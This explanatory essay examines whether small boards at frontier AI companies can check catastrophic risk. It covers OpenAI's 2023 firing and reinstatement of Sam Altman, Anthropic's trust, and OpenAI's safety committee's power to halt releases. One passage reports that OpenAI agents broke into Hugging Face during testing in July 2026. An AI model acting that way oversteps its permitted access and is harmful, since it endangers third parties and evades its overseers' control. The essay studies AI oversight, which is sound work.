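# Whether a small corporate board can check catastrophic risk from frontier AI

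## What a board does, and what an adequate check would require

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for overseeing a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the board also has the formal power to halt work on a model it thinks is too dangerous. These boards are small. OpenAI's had six members in November 2023, and so did Anthropic's in October 2026. Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Whether a handful of directors can catch and stop a failure of that size depends a good deal on ordinary facts about how boards work.

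### Who picks the directors, and what they decide

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors. In young technology companies, venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they buy a stake, as *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its sitting directors commonly choose new ones. OpenAI's board in 2023 was the board of a nonprofit. Anthropic lets a body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect a majority of its directors.

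Directors select and oversee the leaders who run the company, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Fan and Nguyen write that start-up boards also approve budgets, pay and stock options, and advise on long-term choices such as selling the company. Boards approve major policies and delegate detailed work to committees, which usually cover the accounts, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. An AI company may add a safety committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026): Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Managers decide nearly everything else, including which experiments to run, how to train a model and how to respond to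 an odd test result.

Boards usually meet only a few times a year, often quarterly, with extra meetings for a deal or a crisis. AI companies move faster than that. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and on June 9 it put a model of the same class, with added safeguards, on general sale. A board that met strictly once a quarter would have met at most once in between. Anthropic's directors may well have talked far more often, but quarterly meetings alone would not have been enough.

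Most of what directors know when they meet comes from the managers they oversee, who write the board papers, choose which test results to summarise and decide who presents them. Economists regard this as an ordinary hazard of delegation, because the person doing the work knows more about it than the person who asked for it, and may want something different. OpenAI's directors made a complaint of this kind in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

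One remedy is to appoint insiders, directors who are also executives or employees of the company. They already know the work, so they have a fair chance of noticing when a slide leaves something out. But they also have to oversee their own work, and often their own boss. OpenAI's 2023 board had three insiders: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors, who did not work at the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, chief executive of GeoSim Systems; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

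Anthropic's board has seven seats, one of them vacant in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the six directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are insiders. Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are outside directors. If the six split three to three, the chief executive normally breaks the tie.

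OpenAI's board of six was small, but not unusually so. The average American board had 8.6 directors in both 2024 and 2025, according to *US Board Composition Trends* by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Glass Lewis also put board independence at 77.5%. "Independent" is a stricter standard than "outside" because a director must pass a formal test of ties to the company. Half of OpenAI's directors were on the payroll, so its board was further from the norm in make-up than in size. *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that board size affects how well directors deliberate and oversee managers. Whether a larger board would catch more mistakes depends on whether its directors would all make the same ones.

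Directors at these companies also owe duties to more parties than directors usually do. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI now runs its business through one. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, state that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement gives directors room to delay a profitable model for safety's sake but does not specify when they must do so.

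### What sets an extinction-level failure apart

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Catastrophic risk from such models means the risk of mass death or of an irreversible loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. People who work on AI disagree sharply about how likely these outcomes are. The Standard reported that Anthropic has warned its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people.

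Boards routinely handle serious risks, mostly by learning from failure. When a drug harms patients, the maker withdraws it, investigators work out why, and the next drug goes through a better trial. Extinction would make this impossible because nobody would be left to learn. So would a loss of control that humans could not reverse, even if people survived. A board would therefore have to be right the first time about a kind of event it had never seen.

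That leads to a second difficulty, a shortage of evidence. Directors of an oil company can ask how many wells blow out in a typical year and what the warning signs were, but directors of an AI company have no such count for a loss of human control. The smaller incidents that do happen can teach a company something about how people pass on warnings and respond under pressure, but they offer little guidance on how often a small incident grows into a very large one. A run of years without disaster is also weak reassurance when each new model can do things the last one could not.

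Shareholders in an ordinary company risk the money they invest, and they elect the directors who look after it. An extinction-level failure would mostly kill people who own no shares in the company, do not work there and have no say in who sits on its board. A PBC's directors are supposed to consider those people's interests, which gives them some protection, but much less than a vote would. Lawsuits and insurance, the usual protections for harmed outsiders, work only if there are survivors and a solvent company to pay them.

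Directors would die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful, but some of them also stand to gain far more than the average person at risk. According to NPR, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, two of whom sit on the board, holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Someone with that much to gain could sincerely judge a gamble worth taking even if most of the people exposed to it would refuse if asked.

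### Five conditions for a working check

A board can prevent a catastrophe only if five things go right in order. A gas leak in a block of flats where a residents' committee controls the gas supply illustrates each one.

1. Someone inside the company sees a warning sign. It might be a test result, a strange entry in a log or an employee's unease. The step can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody ran the right test, and Anthropic has told investors it cannot promise to "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction". In the flats, a resident smells gas on the stairs.

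2. The warning reaches the directors in time, meaning while there is still something to stop. Managers have to pass it up, and pass it up early. Directors who hear only about release decisions will hear too late of a model that does its damage during training or while the company is using it internally. The resident phones the committee that afternoon and does not wait for next month's meeting.

3. The directors understand what they have heard. After the 2023 crisis OpenAI had a three-member board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, said it needed people who really understood AI, as MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, reported. The committee members recognise the smell as gas and do not blame the bins.

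4. The understanding leads them to act. Stopping work on a model costs revenue, annoys staff and investors, and may hand the lead to a competitor, all on the strength of a danger that has not yet happened. The committee shuts off the gas although it is January and every flat will go cold.

5. The decision holds. OpenAI's directors did act in 2023, whatever the merits of their decision, and within five days Altman was on his way back as chief executive. The valve stays shut overnight, and no shivering tenant reopens it with a spanner.

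A check fails if any one of these five steps fails. Even a capable, brave board is no use if it never hears the warning or if the company ignores its orders. If each step worked 90% of the time and the failures were independent, all five would work together only about 59% of the time.

The five conditions don't account for false alarms. Directors who halted every model at the first odd test result would meet all five, but their company would soon fail. The conditions are therefore the minimum for a check on catastrophe, and a good board would have to meet them without halting every model.

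### Two views of the small board

Supporters of control by a small board argue that the companies know their models better than anyone, to the extent that anyone understands them. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, concluded in his interview with NPR that society therefore has to work with the companies. On this view, a few informed directors with the power to stop work can meet the same evening and examine details of an unreleased model that would help an attacker or a rival if they leaked. The directors are also accountable, because they are identifiable people with legal duties and someone has the power to replace them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, present Anthropic's trust as an innovative answer to the question of whether corporate governance can keep AI development safe. They advised the company on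 the trust, so they are hardly neutral, but many people without that connection would agree that a check works best when it is close to what it checks.

The handling of Mythos is some evidence for them. Gadinis credited the delay of several months in its release partly to the trust and the founders being aligned. He also pointed out that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time, when a company has less to lose by waiting. If the trust and the founders agreed, neither had to overrule the other, so the episode shows a company restraining itself far more clearly than it shows a board restraining a company.

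Opponents object that no small group chosen within a company should decide on risks that everyone bears. Part of their case is about incentives. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back a powerful model, Anthropic's founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. The employees' combined holdings are worth an estimated $232 billion, and Tallarita expects the share price to react when safety decisions hurt profits. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view of the founders' power in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his review of the company's filing, and added that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

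Different share rules or different trustees might ease those worries, but no change to the share rules would answer the opponents' other objection, that the board lacks the standing to decide. Even if the directors were wise, had no money at stake and met all five conditions every time, they would still be a few people deciding how much danger everyone else should live with, and most of humanity had no part in choosing them. The five conditions test only whether a check works, so they can't settle who ought to hold it. Supporters tend to reply on practical grounds that an outside body with better standing but no knowledge of the model could easily fail the third condition, and that the board is the check that exists until some outside body has both knowledge and power.

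Some proposals fall between the two camps. Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, but the board would still make the decision about a dangerous model.

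## OpenAI's six directors and the firing of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later the board agreed to take him back. The people involved still disagree about why the four fired him. Their reasons matter for whether a small board can check catastrophic risk, because recognizing a dangerous model takes different skills from deciding that a chief executive can't be trusted.

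### Nine directors become six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left that spring, as did Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's companies. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. The remaining directors had filled none of the three seats by November, so the board had three insiders (Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired it) and three outside directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner).

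All three who left were outside directors. Before they left, outside directors held six of the nine seats and could have removed Altman on their own. Afterward they held three of six, so they needed an insider to join them.

The board had plenty of formal power. OpenAI was a nonprofit that had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing, and the nonprofit's directors controlled that subsidiary. Investors could earn profits up to a cap but did not elect directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a design "structured to resist pressure from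 investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But the design worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

### From Friday to Wednesday

D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with the directors, without Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman described the call that night in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted. The board said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and that this had made its job harder. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news only just before the public did.

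By Saturday the company's managers were trying to calm the staff. One internal memo ruled out malfeasance as the cause of the firing, which probably made the decision harder to defend. Altman meanwhile set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #16*. Altman has said he meant to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. He also told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

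Investors pressed for his return over the same weekend, and some looked into suing the directors. Many employees had money at stake too. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and nobody expected the sale to go ahead if the company collapsed.

On Sunday 19 November Altman went back to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

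The employees' letter became public on Monday morning, three days after the dismissal, with about 500 signatures. By that night, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. They called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They said that unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever also posted that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, which left only three of the four directors who had removed Altman still supporting the decision.

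Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal, and by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor and Summers. In return, Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers, and he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Even so, the usual corporate advice strongly favoured him. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, told MacLellan that the new board should "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman", because instability at the top demoralises staff. That advice is sensible for most companies but awkward for a board whose main purpose is to overrule the chief executive when necessary.

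### What the outside directors say nobody told them

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and she learned of it on Twitter.

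She also complained about Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and the board did not know that he owned the fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the fund at $175 million and adds that OpenAI's own investors would receive none of its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and his defenders describe his ownership as a legal stopgap that let OpenAI set it up quickly. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why his fellow directors had to find out about it for themselves.

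Toner also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives two examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

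The warnings that led to Altman's dismissal came from other managers. In October 2023 two executives told the board that they could not trust him and described his behaviour as "psychological abuse", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had come to them with "grave concerns" and believed Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", as BGR reported. Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of workplace messages to make the case against Altman and Brockman, and sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. Murati also voiced doubts to directors and helped to document Altman's conduct.

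Altman also had a personal dispute with Toner. He objected to an academic paper she had co-written that October, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on caution about releases. Toner says he then misled other directors to push her off the board. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her saying that by November the four directors who voted against him "just couldn't believe" what he told them.

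OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and commentators disagree about how much this mattered. One anonymous critic argued that they had missed little, because software developers could already use the underlying model, GPT-3.5. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that ChatGPT was a consumer product that imitated a person, and that the board should have known it was coming. Developers' earlier access makes the launch less alarming as a safety matter, but the directors couldn't weigh a release they didn't know about. Toner has given more than one explanation for why the board wasn't told. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview for Swiss public radio, she said it showed how fast these companies make decisions under competitive pressure. If so, an honest chief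 executive might also have forgotten to tell the board.

### The same complaints under oath

Several of these people repeated their complaints in sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, which a federal court in Oakland heard in the spring of 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, claiming that they "stole a charity" when they added a for-profit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). His lawyers needed the jury to doubt Altman's honesty, so the former directors were useful witnesses.

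Toner testified by video that she was not surprised nobody had told her about ChatGPT, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said her evidence described a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley, also on video, spoke of "buckets of concerns" that included lies and resistance to oversight.

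Murati's evidence is harder to dismiss as the grievance of an ousted director, since she had worked closely with Altman and supported his return. She said Altman would tell a colleague one thing and someone else the opposite, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

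Altman testified in May. Asked whether he was an honest person, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when Musk's lawyer challenged the wording. He agreed he had heard people call him deceptive, and said repeatedly that he had not seen the testimony of the former colleagues who criticised him.

OpenAI won the trial, but the court never ruled on whether Altman had misled his directors. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He announced an appeal. An antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open that month, according to SFist's *Federal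 Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

### The WilmerHale review and Altman's side

WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI hired after Altman's return, conducted the fullest inquiry into his dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without giving important partners advance notice or hearing Altman's response to their concerns.

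The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Altman conceded that he should have dealt more gracefully with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI, and apologised. He has not accepted the accusation that he habitually deceives people. According to the New Yorker investigation, directors pressed him on a call after the dismissal to admit to a pattern of deception, and he told them, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't remember saying this but doesn't deny it.

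The review warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers supervised it, and both owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI never explained how the lawyers reached their judgement and shared the report with nobody inside or outside the company. Outsiders can't check whether "did not require his removal" covers a few minor lapses or a long record of evasions. The phrase is also much weaker than a finding that he had been honest with the board.

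The finding about product safety is better supported, because both sides agree on it. Shear, who had no part in the decision, asked the directors for their reasons when he took over and then wrote that they "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (*Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). In The Economist, Taylor and Summers later used the review to rebut the idea of a safety emergency, and Marcus pointed out that the old board had never claimed there was one. Reports also circulated that a research breakthrough called Q* had frightened the directors into acting, but Toner called them "totally false" in *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

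### Did fear of extinction drive the board?

Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, argued in The Information that the directors had misapplied the "religion" of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI wiping out humanity. Khosla thought this fear was misplaced and could have held back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He added that founders who stake everything should lead their companies, because good founders bring benefits that far outweigh the harm bad ones do.

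This explanation of the dismissal doesn't fit the evidence well. WilmerHale and the directors gave loss of trust as the cause, and Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Khosla is right that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and people who think AI could kill everyone will probably mind more than most when a chief executive misreports a safety approval. Their beliefs may have made Altman's candour matter more to them. But a director with no opinion about extinction could also object to learning by accident about a $175 million fund.

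Khosla's broader argument about founders works much better for a venture fund than for humanity. An investor who backs a bad founder loses only the stake, while a good founder may return it a hundredfold, so backing bold people pays on average. If a founder's mistake could kill everyone, the loss has no such limit, and a long run of good founders would not make up for it. Khosla's firm had also invested in OpenAI, which doesn't make him wrong but does give him a financial interest.

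### Hearing the warning and making the decision hold

The board did best on the middle conditions of the five. People inside the company noticed a problem, and the directors eventually heard about it, believed it and acted. But they heard about it by chance. OpenAI's ordinary reporting ran through the chief executive, and by Toner's account it had been failing for years. The board learned more only when a few senior people went around him, one of them so nervous that he sent disappearing messages. If Sutskever and Murati had kept quiet, the three outside directors would have lacked both the documents and the fourth vote.

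This is fairly good evidence that a chief executive can keep a part-time board uninformed without doing anything dramatic. The evidence holds whether or not Altman meant to deceive anyone, because the directors knew too little either way. A better-informed chair would not have helped the outside directors much, since the chair was Brockman, the company's president.

The fifth condition failed outright, though no judge, regulator or shareholder overturned the vote. The directors gave way because nearly everyone who could do OpenAI's work was ready to do it elsewhere. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the board could have kept its authority over OpenAI while the staff continued the same work at Microsoft. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported that Toner thought a company lawyer was trying to intimidate her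 when he warned of the directors' liability if OpenAI collapsed. She answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. She may well have been right about the nonprofit's duties, but hardly any of the staff would have gone along with destroying the company.

I am less sure whether better preparation would have saved the decision. The directors gave employees one vague sentence and no evidence, left Microsoft out until the last moment and, by WilmerHale's account, did not foresee that the firing would throw the company into turmoil. Publishing a list of examples might have kept some of the staff on their side. But the secrecy had a purpose, because a warning would have let Altman organise his defence earlier, and he proved very good at that. Staff also had a large share sale pending and a rival offer of jobs for everyone, so I doubt that a well-written memo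 would have been enough.

A decision to halt a model might fare differently from the firing. Employees rallied around a popular boss whom the board accused of something it would not describe. If the directors had instead shown them a test result suggesting that a new model could escape human control, many would have had reason to back a halt, if only for their own safety. But halting a model leaves the chief executive in place, and a reluctant one could keep reopening the question. The events of 2023 show that investors, a large partner and the staff can together undo a board's decision, but not how often those groups would oppose one made for safety. A commentator in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* argued that if the nonprofit board was powerless over the company, it was probably good to expose that.

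The episode offers very little evidence on whether a board could detect a dangerous model, because the directors faced no such model and had no alarming test result to interpret. The closest case was the misreported GPT-4 approvals. They show that a board can be misinformed about a procedure, but nobody has shown that the features in question could have caused a catastrophe. Toner's testimony points to a deeper problem with the tests themselves. She called the making of AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the methods of OpenAI's safety board had grown only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even with a perfectly candid chief executive, the directors would still have been relying on the results of those methods.

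In 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). But a few days later, Toner told Axios that she wanted to give the new board a chance because it had structures that hers had been unable to put in place (*Helen Toner*, 2024). OpenAI has since added more, including the safety committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

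In November 2026, Nilay Patel interviewed her for The Verge's podcast Decoder. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that when Patel asked whether she would vote the same way again, she said of course, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users intend is not on course to be solved, while OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI for more and more of the work of building the next models. She said her position on Altman's trustworthiness was clear, but she thought his trustworthiness was the wrong thing to rely on. She told Patel that we are in pretty bad shape if our hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, and that she wants different structures that bring in more people with more points of view.

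## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt releases

The main safety structure OpenAI has added since Toner left the board is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a handful of directors who can stop the company from releasing a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay. Outsiders don't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed, so they can judge the committee's powers much more easily than how it has used them.

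### From advice to authority

OpenAI's board set up the safety committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, left the company. Leike complained as he left that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". At first the committee could only advise. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Altman, who was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of the company he ran. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

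Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter took over as chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until the company dealt with its concerns. Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But by November 2025 all four members were directors, so the committee had also lost its employee members, who worked with the models every day.

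### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its business from the nonprofit, which would be left to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

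In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, provided that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The Safety and Security Committee remained part of the Foundation. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the committee's position in the most detail.

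On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against other interests as a PBC's directors normally must. They must ignore lost sales, even if a delay would cost a billion dollars. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, but a director who wants to release a model can still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a more reckless competitor get ahead. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides this, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

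Under the memorandum, the SSC also has "an effective approval right" over Group's actions relating to safety and security. If approval has its usual meaning, managers need the committee's explicit agreement before they act. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and Group, which OpenAI had to give to the California attorney general but has not published.

The committee's clearest power is over releases. It can require Group to reduce a risk before releasing a model, and it can halt the release altogether, even when the model passes the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework still did not mention the committee's power to overrule it.

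As chair, Kolter may not sit on Group's board, but he may observe all its board and committee meetings. He also receives all the safety information that Group's directors receive. This partly meets the second condition, that warnings reach the directors in time. It would have helped less in 2023, when the board's own papers contained too little information.

The agreements are also vaguer about the period before a release. The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its approval right may well cover training and internal use. But halting a release is the strongest measure either attorney general names, and neither mentions a power to stop a training run. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, when there was no release to halt.

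According to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But they changed who else can enforce those powers. OpenAI must warn the California attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. Foundation directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and Group's senior managers every quarter. A San Francisco court decides any disagreement about the agreement. The SSC therefore has a possible ally who can't leave to work for Microsoft and is willing to sue. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

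Investors also gained some power. Shareholders other than the Foundation can now remove directors of Group by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). They can't vote Kolter out, because he isn't on that board, but they could remove other members of his committee from it, and those members might take that into account.

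Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" when the deal closed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try in 2023 when it fired Altman, but he was reinstated five days later.

### Members, time and staff

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, giving it five members if all four from 2024 have stayed. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano has spent most of his career on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nakasone knows cyber operations, Seligman is a lawyer, and D'Angelo runs Quora. This is more relevant expertise than most boards could offer. But until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only AI researcher, so the other members would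 have found it hard to challenge him on a technical point or to replace him if he were ill in the week of a launch.

All the committee's members are part-time, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. Critics have worried about this from the start. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and his colleagues at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it still had no chief executive.

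Taylor, who chairs both boards, came close to answering this criticism when he testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, because Group does the research and "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He has a point about research, since a second laboratory at the Foundation would duplicate much of Group's work. But the SSC's job is to check whether Group ensures safety, and for that it needs at least a few people who don't report to Altman and can spend a week reading test logs. Outside assessors might do some of this work. OpenAI announced the first assessors in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but they will help the committee only if it receives their findings.

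If the SSC is short of staff, OpenAI's managers are not obviously to blame. Under the California agreement, Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to models and unpublished research. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, so the directors could insist on a technical staff for the SSC. If they have not done so, either they think the committee can manage without one or they don't want to press Group for it.

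### Nine directors on both boards

The second explanation is easier to believe because nearly the same people sit on both boards. In early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also served on Group's board. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano became the second about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the restructuring, counted two such directors out of eleven and called this the bare minimum.

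The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's strongest sanction, its power to remove Group's directors, because nine of the eleven people who would vote on a removal are themselves Group directors. It also affects the SSC. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards and make up a majority of the five-member committee, so they may oversee a launch for Group and then decide for the Foundation whether to stop it. OpenAI has agreed to give directors who sit on both boards annual training on their duties, from outside lawyers and Group's compliance chief.

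Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of ten directors with commercial links to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two large customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman's stakes in several suppliers and partners are worth more than $2 billion in total, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

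D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the SSC. Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, and the *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. His vote to fire Altman in 2023 suggests that he is not timid, but halting a major model could cost him money in more than one way.

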